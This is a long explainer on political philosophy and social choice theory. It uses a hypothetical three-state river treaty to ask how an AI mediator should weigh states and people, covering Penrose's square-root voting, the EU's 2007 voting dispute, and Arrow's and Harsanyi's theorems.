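If every state counts the same, a country can increase its weight by splitting into several. In 1944, Soviet negotiators planning the United Nations asked for a seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics. They settled for two extra seats, and from 1945 Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own votes in the General Assembly, although Moscow directed their foreign policy. When the Soviet Union broke up, its territory went from three seats to fifteen. East and West Germany lost one of their two seats by uniting.

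Splitting a state would also work in the river case. If A split into three states with the same average gains as before, P would beat Q by three votes to two. The sum of the national averages would be 21 for P and 18 each for Q and R, although nobody's life had changed. The population-weighted total for P would still be 690 million points.

Nobody dissolved the Soviet Union or divided Germany to gain votes at the UN, and few governments would give up a third of their territory for an extra ally in a water dispute. The UN also controls entry, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto an applicant. But this control gives strong states influence over which states count, even under a rule meant to protect the weak from them. *Schrödinger's Sovereign* (2025), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that recognition depends on the political will of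 powerful observers and not on objective criteria. That is too sweeping for most of the 193 UN members, whose statehood nobody seriously questions, but it describes contested cases well, such as that of Taiwan, which has about 23 million people and no seat.

### Counting each person once

The alternative is to ignore borders and count people. Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, whether the victim is a neighbour or a stranger on another continent. In the river case, this means a lost harvest in C counts as much as an equally bad one in A. Philosophers call such views cosmopolitan because they treat individuals everywhere as the basic objects of moral concern.

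Charles Beitz reached a similar conclusion from Rawls's own theory. Rawls had argued that a just society limits the effects of luck, such as being born to rich or poor parents. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz replied that being born in a country with oil or good soil is luck too, and that trade and investment tie countries together closely enough for questions of justice to arise between them. As the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan summarises it, Beitz and Thomas Pogge concluded that Rawls's principles should apply between individuals across societies, not just within each one.

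Pogge (1994) argues in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that it matters a great deal whether someone is born in Mexico or the United States, though it hardly matters whether they are born in Kansas or Iowa, and that this difference needs a justification beyond the border itself. Pogge also doubts that "a people" is a clear enough idea for Rawls's theory, because official borders in many places don't follow language, culture or history, and a group can be more or less of a people.

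Someone who counts persons equally can still reject plan P. Singer is a utilitarian, so he would add up everyone's gains. Beitz and Pogge care most about the worst-off, as Rawls does within a single society. If the poorest people in the basin are C's fishers, who lose 8 points each under P, a follower of Pogge could reject P without giving any weight to states.

One objection is that small nations could become permanent minorities. Suppose each treaty in a series gains every person in A 1 point and costs every person in C 9 points. Each treaty adds 100 million points in A and subtracts 90 million in C, so a mediator that adds up gains will favour it. After ten treaties, each person in A has gained 10 points and each person in C has lost 90. C's government would veto the treaties, but an adjudicator following the same rule could impose the same losses on C. Cosmopolitans who give priority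 to the worse-off can reply that C's losses would weigh more with each treaty until the total turned negative. They can also reply that state equality can create permanent minorities too, since the 100 million people in A always lose if B and C always vote together.

Another objection is that some choices belong to a community, and counting its members' interests one by one leaves those choices out. Suppose C has decided, after years of argument, to keep its fishing towns although most voters would be richer without them. A mediator that looked only at household gains would count the benefit of cheap electricity but ignore that decision. A cosmopolitan can answer that self-government is valuable because people value it, so the mediator can include it in the score. That works in principle, but nobody has a good way to decide how much weight to give it.

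Pogge's own proposal shows that a cosmopolitan can leave governments in charge. Each people would keep full control of its natural resources, including the right to leave them in the ground, but would pay a tax on whatever it extracted, and the proceeds would go to the global poor. The tax could also cover water used for discharging pollutants. Humanity would hold something like preferred stock in the planet, which "confers no control but a share of the material benefits". A would still decide whether to build the dam, but would owe something for the resources it used. A follower of Rawls might support something similar in practice. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, thought the two camps might converge on policy to some extent, but that nobody could know how far until cosmopolitans had a theory as detailed as Rawls's.

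### Who is affected?

The third position is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Only the United States has legal authority over him, but under the principle, people everywhere should have a say.

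The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that including everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could entitle people to vote in other countries' elections. Fung and Gray recall that a Latin American friend told Dahl, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in US elections because the results affect them so much.

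The principle is also circular. Whether C's fishers are affected depends on whether A builds a large dam, which depends on who takes part in the decision. In a 2007 article, Robert Goodin proposed including everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. His proposal removes the circularity but no longer singles out the fishers, because most big decisions might possibly affect almost anyone. Goodin would therefore give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every such decision.

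Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, consider a narrower rule that gives people a vote on the laws they are subject to. On a simple reading, this would exclude C's fishers from a decision about A's dam, since A's laws don't govern them. Goodin and Arrhenius find serious difficulties even in the best version of the rule, and conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement it anyway.

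### Power in proportion to stakes

Including everyone is less of a problem if most people have very little weight. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey 2010) proposes that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes, which includes more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake. One person, one vote is the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes fail to show equal respect, because they let people with little at stake outvote people with a lot to lose.

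They back this up with a small theorem. Take two options, x and y, and let I(x) be how well a person's life goes under x. Give that person a voting weight of

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can make a gain count for more when it goes to somebody badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, the option with the larger total of f(I) wins. The proof takes only a line, since each side's votes add up to what its supporters stand to gain. The rule also rules out cycles, in which a majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x, because it ranks all options by a single total.

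As an example, we can compare P with R in the river case, assuming that f leaves the points unchanged and that everyone in a group gets the group's average.

| Group | People (millions) | Gain per person under P | Gain per person under R | Votes for | Combined stake (millions of points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, on the river | 10 | 6 | 5 | P | 10 |
| A, elsewhere | 90 | 6 | 3.9 | P | 190 |
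| B, on the river | 10 | -4 | 5 | R | 90 |
| B, elsewhere | 30 | 4 | 2.3 | P | 50 |
| C, on the river | 5 | -8 | 6 | R | 70 |
| C, elsewhere | 5 | 10 | 0 | P | 50 |

If each person has one vote, P wins by 135 million to 15 million. If votes are proportional to stakes, P still wins, by 300 to 160, but R's share of the vote rises from 10 percent to about 35. The margin of 140 equals the difference between the two plans' population-weighted totals, 690 and 550.

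A mediator that adds up everyone's gains and losses has already taken stakes into account. A fisher who loses 8 points lowers the total by 8, while a city-dweller who gains a tenth of a point hardly changes it. Stakes need separate treatment when people vote, because a vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. If the mediator adds up gains and losses but also gives the fishers extra weight because they are more affected, it counts their stakes twice. There may still be a case for extra weight, but it needs a different justification.

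Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme uses the function f to give priority to people who are badly off. Suppose everyone in the basin starts at 10 points and f is the logarithm, so that a point matters more the fewer one has. P still narrowly beats R. If the river people start at 9, R wins. The result can therefore depend on how poor the fishers are to begin with, which neither of the original tables for the river shows.

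The mediator also has to measure stakes separately for every pair of options. People in B who live away from the river gain 4 points under both P and Q, so they have no stake in the choice between them, but they would lose out if R replaced P. A mediator with a short list of plans can make these comparisons. The list also limits Goodin's circle, because the people affected are those for whom the listed plans differ. But this means that whoever draws up the list also decides who counts as affected.

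Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is useful even if somebody can measure all these stakes, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they would choose. An AI might confidently predict that moving a village would change its inhabitants' lives completely, but still need to ask them whether they'd prefer the new houses.

### Who measures the stakes?

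Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, support proportional weights but object to building a theory of justice into them. People disagree about what justice requires, and weights based on one answer would keep voters from deciding the question. This objection is especially serious for an AI mediator, because a company that chose the function f in advance would have settled a moral dispute between A, B and C before the delegations arrived.

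In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, a person's weight is how much the two options differ for that person, so someone whose life changes more gets more weight. Angell and Huseby therefore seem mistaken in another of their objections, that under the rule two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision greatly changes one person's life and barely affects the other's.

A simple example shows the appeal of weighting votes in proportion to stakes. Three voters face three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass, and each voter gets what matters most to them. Diplomats do something similar when they trade concessions across several issues.

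Rich people and countries usually have more property at risk, so stake weighting could favour them. Angell and Huseby answer that a large loss may matter less to a billionaire than losing a traditional site does to a poor community. This answer works only if whoever measures the stakes counts more than money, which the IMF's quota formula doesn't do. Measurement can also change behaviour. Pogge decided against adjusting payments from the resource tax for inequality within countries, partly because governments might then neglect their poor to receive more. A mediator that gave extra weight to vulnerable riverside villages would have the same problem if a government could get better terms by leaving the villages without flood defences.

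Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have suggested a rule that needs less measurement, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and spreads it over the decisions they care about. A mediator handling ten disputes among the same states could adapt this by giving each state 100 points to divide among the disputes. A state that claimed a huge stake in the fishing dispute would then have less influence over the tariff. But somebody would still have to decide whether the 100 points go to each state or to each million people. Angell and Huseby object that more collective decisions affect some people than others, so equal totals can leave some with less control over their own lives.

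The rule that nobody should judge their own case is a weaker objection to stake weighting than it may seem. Personal interests interfere with a judge's duty to apply the law impartially, but voters and negotiators are allowed to pursue their own interests, and proportional weights also give more weight to people with strong interests on the other side. The danger is greater when only one side has large stakes and the losses are spread thinly over millions of people, who may never notice them. Proportional weights count those people only if whoever measures the stakes includes them.

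### People who can't sign

A dam may last a century, so most of the people it affects may not be born yet. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent those who can't represent themselves, in proportion to their stakes, and think the electorate as a whole is the best trustee for future generations. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö argues that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. Derek Parfit's well-known non-identity problem lends some support to this view. Large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so most of the people alive in 2150 would not have existed under a different policy, and it's hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Even if that is right, few people would conclude that a mediator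 can ignore whether the river will still have fish in 2150.

Counting future people can change which option wins under population weighting. Suppose A's population will halve by 2100, C's will double and B's will stay the same, while the gains per person don't change. Weighted by the populations of 2100, P scores 400 million points, Q 430 million and R 380 million. Q wins instead of P, and the result depends on a forecast of birth rates and migration. State equality avoids the forecast, and a state can act as a kind of trustee for future people because it normally outlives its citizens. Rawls wanted peoples to maintain their territory's capacity to support them in perpetuity, but governments that face an election next year are often poor trustees.

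People without a state do worst under state equality. A stateless family on the riverbank has no government to represent it, and an indigenous people whose government disagrees with it about the dam has none that will argue its case. Green notes that some non-state communities may share the features that make states worthy of respect, which would weaken the case for counting only states. Population weighting includes the stateless family only if the mediator counts residents rather than citizens. Stake weighting includes the family regardless of citizenship, as long as someone knows it is there.

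Such people don't necessarily need a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, something may have gone wrong and deserves a closer look. An AI mediator could use this tripwire without a theory of voting weights. Before proposing plan P, it could report that 15 million river people in B and C would be worse off than with no treaty, and ask their governments what they intend to do about it.

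### Where the positions really conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because these positions answer different questions. The arguments for state equality mostly concern who must consent, Singer, Beitz and Pogge are mainly concerned with whose welfare matters, and the all-affected principle is about who should have a say. A mediator could partly follow all three by proposing only agreements that every government can sign, judging them by what they do for people, and consulting those most affected before choosing one.

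The conflict remains when governments could sign several different deals, as on the river. Someone who thinks that equals should benefit equally from their cooperation has a reason to prefer Q, which has the higher sum of national averages, while anyone who adds up personal gains will prefer P. Vattel's argument doesn't support choosing Q, because a right to refuse a treaty isn't a right to an equal share of its benefits, and Green's doesn't either. Rawls's equal representatives come closer, but he used them to choose general rules. Theories of equality between persons might offer another argument, but *Social equality and democratic authority*, a paper of December 2025, finds that one common account explains well when people should share authority but not why they should share it equally, and that its rival has the opposite weakness. Even a combination of the two would give states an equal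 say, not equal weight for their welfare. So the case for giving each state a veto is much stronger than the case for counting its gains equally.

People who agree that everyone counts the same still disagree about whether to choose P or R, because the choice depends on how much priority the worst-off should have. The choice matters more for an adjudicator than for a mediator. C can refuse a mediator's bad proposal, but once it has agreed to a binding decision, only the adjudicator's weights protect its fishers.

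## If people should count equally, should votes follow population?

Giving each government in a council votes in proportion to its population doesn't generally give people equal influence, because the voting has two stages. Citizens first shape their own government's position. The governments then vote, and each casts all its votes the same way. If 51 percent of a country want a treaty, its minister votes yes on behalf of everyone, including the 49 percent who don't. The number of votes each government should have therefore depends on how citizens' views usually shape their government's position.

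### Penrose's square root

Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician, studied this problem in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. He wanted every citizen of every member state to have the same chance of changing the result. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that each person supports or opposes a proposal as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else.

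Take a country with n voters, where n is odd. One person's vote decides the national result only if the other n − 1 voters split exactly in half. If j is half of n − 1, the others can vote in 2^(2j) different ways, and (2j)!/(j!)² of these are ties. The chance of being decisive is therefore

(2j)! / ((j!)² × 2^(2j))

With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of these are ties, so the chance is 0.375. For large n, a standard approximation for factorials reduces the expression to

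1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πn))

With 101 voters, one voter's exact chance of tipping the national result is 0.0796, and the approximation gives 0.0794. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) explain in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that someone in a country four times as large has half the chance of tipping the result, not a quarter.

A citizen changes the council's decision only by tipping the national vote in a case where the nation's vote tips the council. The citizen's influence is the first chance multiplied by the second. The first shrinks with the square root of population, so to make the product equal everywhere, each country's voting power has to grow with the square root of population. For the three river states, if everyone votes, the numbers are:

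| State | People (millions) | Chance that one person decides the national vote | Square root of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 1 in 12,500 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 1 in 7,900 | 6.3 |
| C | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 3.2 |

A person in A would have about three times as much influence as a person in C if A had ten times C's voting power, and about a third as much if the two states had equal power. Penrose's rule lies between population weighting and state equality. By this measure, a Tuvaluan has about 390 times as much influence in the General Assembly as an Indian, rather than the 150,000 times that their countries' populations alone would suggest.

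### Votes are not power

Penrose's result concerns voting power, and a member's share of the power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose the river states set up a council with square-root weights of 10, 6.3 and 3.2 votes, and a decision needs more than half of the 19.5 votes. A has 51 percent of the votes, so it wins every time, and B and C have no power even though together they hold almost half the votes.

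Governments have made this mistake themselves. In the first council of the European Economic Community, from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could not change any result in those 14 years, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes with about half a percent of its population. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

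Changing the threshold changes the distribution of power. This is what happens on the river if the weights stay the same:

| Share of votes needed | Who can pass a decision | A's share of power (%) | B's | C's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 50% | A alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | A with B or C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | A with B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | only all three together | 33 | 33 | 33 |

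Under Penrose's rule, the three members should have 51, 32 and 16 percent of the voting power. With only three members, a threshold of 60 percent comes as close to those shares as any threshold can. Raising it to 80 percent leaves C with no voting power, although a higher threshold might seem to protect small states.

With more members, the fit between each member's share of the votes and its share of power can be almost perfect. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, used this fact to design a voting system for the EU. They gave each member votes in proportion to the square root of its population, then calculated everyone's power at different thresholds. When the threshold is low, large members tend to have more power than their share of the votes. When it is close to unanimity, all members have nearly equal power, which favours the small ones. At a threshold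 of about 62 percent, for the 25 members at the time, every member's share of power almost exactly matched its share of the votes.

The press called the proposal the Jagiellonian compromise because it gave the largest states more power than the EU's existing rules but less than the planned ones. About 50 scientists endorsed it in an open letter to the EU's governments, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008). The best threshold changes slightly whenever populations do, so Życzkowski and Słomczyński later offered a simpler formula in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011). The formula, 1/2 + 1/√(πM), depends only on the number of members, M, and gives about 61 percent for 27 members. It suits unions with dozens of members, but for the three river states it gives 83 percent, which would leave C powerless.

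### Poland's campaign

Poland argued for square-root voting in the negotiations over a new EU treaty. Under the rules then in force, Poland had 27 votes to Germany's 29, with less than half of Germany's population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated in 2004 that those rules made Germany only about 5 percent more powerful than Poland, while the double majority in the draft EU constitution would have made Germany twice as powerful. Under the Jagiellonian compromise, Germany would have had about one and a half times Poland's power.

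Before the June 2007 summit, Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński said that Poland was willing "to die" for the square root. Only the Czech Republic supported the proposal, according to The Irish Times' *Poland may block treaty talks over voting reform*. DW's *Compromise* (2007) reported that Kaczyński and his twin brother Lech, the president, also shocked other diplomats by invoking Poland's destruction in the Second World War.

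The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, threatened to go ahead without Poland, and the brothers gave up the square root in exchange for a delay. *Brussels European Council 21/22 June 2007 Presidency Conclusions* (Council of the European Union, 2007) postponed the double majority to November 2014 and let any member ask for the old rules until March 2017. Poland also got easier access to a procedure that lets a minority too small to block a law ask for more talks. Within a week, Kaczyński was saying that the procedure could hold up a decision for two years. Officials who had been in the room told Taylor (*The reform treaty*, 2007) that nobody had mentioned two years to the Poles.

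The double majority is the EU's rule today, although the economist Richard Baldwin thought Poland had won. In *Stranger than fiction*, Baldwin (2007) argued that a ten-year delay was a nice way of saying the double majority would never be adopted. Kurz and colleagues remark that politicians have used Penrose's idea when it suited their interests. That is true of Poland, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is right.

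### How much a national vote reveals

An invented union of seven states shows why Życzkowski and Słomczyński distrust giving states votes in proportion to population. The largest state has 49 million people, who favour a proposal by 25 million to 24 million. Three states of 16 million each oppose it by 12 million to 4 million. Three states of 1 million each favour it by two to one. Four of the seven states vote yes, and they contain 52 percent of the population, so the proposal passes a double majority with thresholds of half the states and half the population. Yet only 39 million of the 100 million people want it. If each state's votes were weighted by the square root of its population, the proposal would get 10 votes out of 22 and fail.

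The example depends on the narrow result in the largest state. If that state had favoured the proposal by 45 million to 4 million, 59 million people across the union would have wanted it, but it would still have failed under the square-root rule. So the best weights depend on how large the majorities behind national votes tend to be, which is a question of fact.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, turned this into a theorem. They wanted the council's decisions to produce the largest possible total of gains minus losses across all citizens, on average. This aim differs from Penrose's, which was equal influence. If u is what a person gains when a proposal passes, with losses counted as negative, the best weight for a country is

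weight = E[sum of u over the country's people, given that its representative votes yes]

where E means the expected value. In words, the weight is the surplus of winners over losers that one should expect in a country after hearing its vote. If everyone cares equally and a yes vote typically means that 62 percent are in favour and 38 percent against, the surplus is 24 percent of the population.

The smallest interesting case has three countries with 1, 1 and 3 people. Each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, and gets 1 point if the preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. The surplus behind a country's vote, meaning supporters minus opponents, is always 1 in a one-person country. The three people in the large country agree a quarter of the time, for a surplus of 3, and otherwise split two to one, for a surplus of 1. Their average surplus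 is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries then form a majority, so the outcome is the same as if each country had one vote.

With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the large country always decides. Its people get 1.5 points in total on average, and the other two countries get nothing on average because they agree with the result only half the time. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, a country loses only if both others disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. Each country keeps half its surplus on average, so the total is (1 + 1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75 points. Proportional votes therefore make these five people worse off as a group. The better rule still doesn't benefit everyone equally, since someone in a small country gets 0.5 points on average and someone in the large one gets 0.25.

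The theorem also implies that if a ruler votes without regard to what the population wants, the vote should get little weight, however large the country, because it is no evidence of what the population would gain. A country whose people care more about the issues should get more weight, much as under stake weighting. The threshold is justified separately from the weights. If the net loss behind a typical no vote is γ times the net gain behind a typical yes vote, the best threshold is γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. The EU's population threshold of 65 percent would be right if γ were about 1.86.

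### Opinions that stop at the border

To find weights for real countries, Barberà and Jackson imagine each population as made up of equal blocks, such as farmers or trade unionists. People within a block always agree, and each block decides independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more blocks, and the opinions of those blocks partly cancel out. With blocks of a million people, A has 100, B has 40 and C has 10, and the best weights are about 8, 5 and 2.5, roughly proportional to the square roots of their populations. If instead every country has the same number of blocks, A's blocks are ten times as large as C's, and the best weights are proportional to population.

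Both of the EU's rival systems were therefore optimal under some assumption. Poland wanted to keep voting weights that fit the model with equal-sized blocks well, and the draft constitution's population votes fit the other model. Barberà and Jackson think neither assumption is realistic. Luxembourg surely has more than one block, but probably fewer than Germany. That suggests weights somewhere between the square root of population and population itself.

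There is a strong reason for votes to follow population more closely. Under Penrose's coin tosses, the average gap between the yes and no camps in a country of n people is √(2n/π), or about 8,000 in A, which has 100 million people. Real national votes are hardly ever that close, because people in the same country share newspapers, parties, traditions and economic interests, which push many of them the same way. If these influences typically produce a gap of 1 percent of the population, the gap is 1 million people in A and 100,000 in C, which is the same ten-to-one ratio as their populations.

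Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, look for the weights that keep the council's vote as close as possible to the result of a referendum of everyone. If a random bias pushes everyone in a country towards yes or no, and the biases of different countries are independent, the best weights are proportional to population. If a common bias also affects all countries, each country should get the same number of extra votes. A plausible intuition is that when opinion moves across borders, even a small country's vote is evidence of what people elsewhere think. The US Electoral College gives each state an equal number of votes plus votes based on population, and the IMF's basic votes work in a similar way, with quotas in place of population.

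Życzkowski and Słomczyński, who defend the square root, answer that these correlations vary from case to case, change over time and may be weakening, so a rule meant to last should assume none. But zero is also an estimate, and a risky one for countries of millions, where a shared tilt of a fraction of a percent is enough to outweigh the randomness of individual votes. Kurz, Maaser and Napel reply that if people really were interchangeable across countries, nobody should mind redrawing the borders to make all constituencies equal in size, which would remove the problem of weights. People do mind, presumably because they think they have something in common with their compatriots.

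### When there are more than two options

Governments rarely negotiate over a simple yes or no. On the river, they would argue about how much water A should release in June. For such choices, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, assume that each person has a preferred amount and that each government defends the preference of its median citizen, so half its people want more and half want less. The council adopts the position of the middle government, with each government weighted by its votes.

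A citizen's chance of being the median person in a country of n people is 1/n, rather than roughly 1/√n. For citizens of different countries to have equal influence, a government's chance of being pivotal in the council therefore has to be proportional to its population. If people's preferences have some component that they share with their compatriots but not with foreigners, and populations are large, the government's chance is close to its Shapley value. This value is calculated by lining up the members in every possible order and, in each order, adding their votes until the total passes the threshold. A member's Shapley value is the share of orders in which its votes take the total past the threshold. Under the linear Shapley rule, this value, rather than the number of votes, should be proportional to population.

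When a council has many members, giving them votes in proportion to population usually makes their voting power close enough to proportional too. In small councils, voting power can be far from proportional. Kurz and colleagues give the example of four members with 42, 25, 24 and 9 percent of the population. If votes follow population, their Shapley values, which measure voting power, are 50, 16.7, 16.7 and 16.7 percent. Changing the votes slightly, to 40, 25, 25 and 10, gives 41.7, 25, 25 and 8.3 percent, which nearly matches the population shares.

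In the even smaller river council, population votes would again give A all the power. Under the linear Shapley rule, A, B and C should have 67, 27 and 7 percent of the power, and the closest three members can get is 67, 17 and 17. They can achieve this by giving A two votes and B and C one each, with more than half needed to decide, so that A can pass a decision with either B or C but not alone. The same rule came closest to Penrose's target, so these three states could adopt it without agreeing on whether power should follow population or its square root.

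For larger groups, Kurz and colleagues find in their paper on egalitarian weights that square-root weights are fairer if most disagreement is within countries, and linear weights are fairer if it is mostly between them. The river states have both kinds of disagreement. Upstream and downstream states want different amounts of water, but all three have fishers and city-dwellers who want different things.

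### Measuring cohesion

Mathematicians have recently begun developing ways to estimate how much compatriots influence one another. They use the Curie-Weiss model from physics, which describes how tiny magnets in a piece of iron line up. The model treats each voter as a magnet pointing to yes or no, and a number β for each country measures how strongly its voters push one another toward the same vote. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues, 2025) estimates β by finding the value that makes the observed votes most likely. The computing this requires grows exponentially with the population, so the calculation is infeasible for a whole country. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth, 2025) gives an approximation that takes the same small amount of computing for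 a population of any size.

If β is below 1, the gap between the two camps grows with the square root of population, as Penrose assumed, but with a larger multiplier. If β is above 1, the gap grows in proportion to population. At 1.1, the model already implies typical results of about 75 to 25. So the square root rule can still hold when votes are correlated, provided people influence each other only weakly, but it fails if something pushes a whole country in the same direction.

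These estimates require records of many votes by the same population, and they assume that countries don't influence each other. Citizens rarely vote on treaties, so the data would probably have to come from polls. *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025) makes this somewhat easier by using only a subset of the votes. Barberà and Jackson have made a preliminary estimate of EU weights from opinion polls.

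### What an AI mediator can see

In Barberà and Jackson's theorem about councils, a country's weight is a guess at its surplus by someone who sees only its vote. If the five people in their example voted directly, they would get 1.875 points on average. The best rule for votes by country gets 1.75, because those votes don't show what each individual wants. An AI mediator that knew what individuals want might therefore do better than that rule, though this is an inference and not a result of theirs.

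A mediator has less need to guess if it can find out how much people gain or lose. In the river example, choosing P over R gives A 200 million more points, B 40 million fewer and C 20 million fewer. If the mediator aims to count each person's gains equally, it can add these numbers directly. Multiplying them by population would count people twice. Penrose's law also gives the mediator no reason to multiply each country's average gain by the square root of its population, because the law corrects for hidden minorities and the average already includes them.

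This only works if the mediator can put gains in different countries on one scale, and if its estimates are better than what the votes reveal. If it knows only how each government votes, it is in the same position as a council and needs the formulas again. It also needs them if the treaty creates a permanent river commission, because the governments will keep voting there after the mediator has finished. With two votes for A and one each for B and C, A and at least one of the others would have to agree to change the dam's operating rules.

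## Can gains in different countries be put on one scale and added?

In the river tables, one point is meant to represent the same benefit in A, B and C, but many economists have denied that any such scale exists. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so nobody can show that an extra pound does more for the poor than for the rich (recounted in Stanton 2010, *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*). If Robbins was right, a mediator can know how each state ranks the plans but not how much more one state gains than another.

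### Rankings that go in a circle

When each government ranks the plans by its national average, Q wins every vote. But a government may listen to only some of its people. Suppose A's government still uses the national average, while B's listens to its cities and C's to its fishers. People in B's cities gain 4 points under P or Q but only 2.3 under R, and we assume they slightly prefer Q to P. C's fishers do best under R and worst under P.

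| State | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | P | R | Q |
| B | Q | P | R |
| C | R | Q | P |

Now B and C prefer Q to P, A and B prefer P to R, and A and C prefer R to Q. Whichever plan the mediator proposes, two of the three states prefer another. If the states vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so the order of the votes determines which plan becomes the treaty.

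The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining the parties' rankings into one overall ranking can meet a certain set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists them. The rule must work for any rankings the parties might have, and it must produce a proper ordering, without cycles. If every party prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must agree. No party may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The overall comparison of two options may depend only on how the parties rank those two, a condition Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

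Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Giving each plan 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. In the table, all three plans get 3 points. If A then moves R to the bottom of its list, Q gets 4 points and P still gets 3. Q is ahead of P, although no state has changed how it ranks those two.

A mediator can sometimes avoid Arrow's impossibility result because the parties' rankings are simpler than Arrow allowed for. If the only issue is how much water A releases in June, and each state prefers amounts closer to its own ideal, majority voting can't go in a circle. Rankings are rarely this simple when a treaty also covers electricity and tariffs.

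The other way out is to use more information than rankings. Arrow ruled this out because he thought comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen replied that someone who evaluates policies for a society may be justified in comparing people's welfare, and may even have to. Using only rankings is easier to defend when the aim is to hold a vote. A mediator deciding which plan to draft is evaluating policies, so Sen's argument applies to it. If it adds up the points behind the rankings in the table, R gets 12.3, Q gets 11 and P gets 2. Totals can't form a cycle, but any flaws in the points carry over to them.

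### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that a mediator has to add, under conditions that look mild. Each party must judge gambles by expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a number and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The mediator must do the same, and everyone must agree on the probabilities. If every party prefers one gamble to another, the mediator must prefer it too. It follows that the mediator's score for any outcome is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

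W = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B + w_C × u_C

The theorem can rule out a plan before anyone chooses the weights. Suppose the national averages also describe how the three governments judge gambles. A one-third chance of P and a two-thirds chance of Q is then worth 4 points to A, 4 to B and 3 to C. Plan R gives them 4, 3 and 3. The gamble is better for B and no worse for the others, so no set of positive weights on the three national averages makes R the best choice. R can win only if the mediator separately counts groups within the states, such as the river people. A government might reasonably answer that it won't settle a river treaty by chance, but it would then be rejecting one of Harsanyi's conditions.

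The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 select Q, and weights of 100, 40 and 10 select P, yet both sets satisfy every condition. The utilities also have no fixed unit. Multiplying all of C's utilities by ten doesn't change C's choices, and dividing C's weight by ten cancels the effect on the weighted sum. A weight of 1 therefore has no meaning until someone defines a unit of utility. Arrow made the same complaint in an interview, saying that he had no objection to adding utilities but "I have nowhere those utilities come from".

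### Choosing the unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, which quotes that remark, propose an answer. Their unit is some change that one can make to any outcome in larger or smaller amounts, such as adding a quantity of some good. It has to pass two tests for every party. More of it must always be better, and adding the same amount to two outcomes must never change which of them the party prefers. If it passes, each party's utility can be scaled so that one unit of the good adds exactly one point:

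u(x plus t units) = u(x) + t

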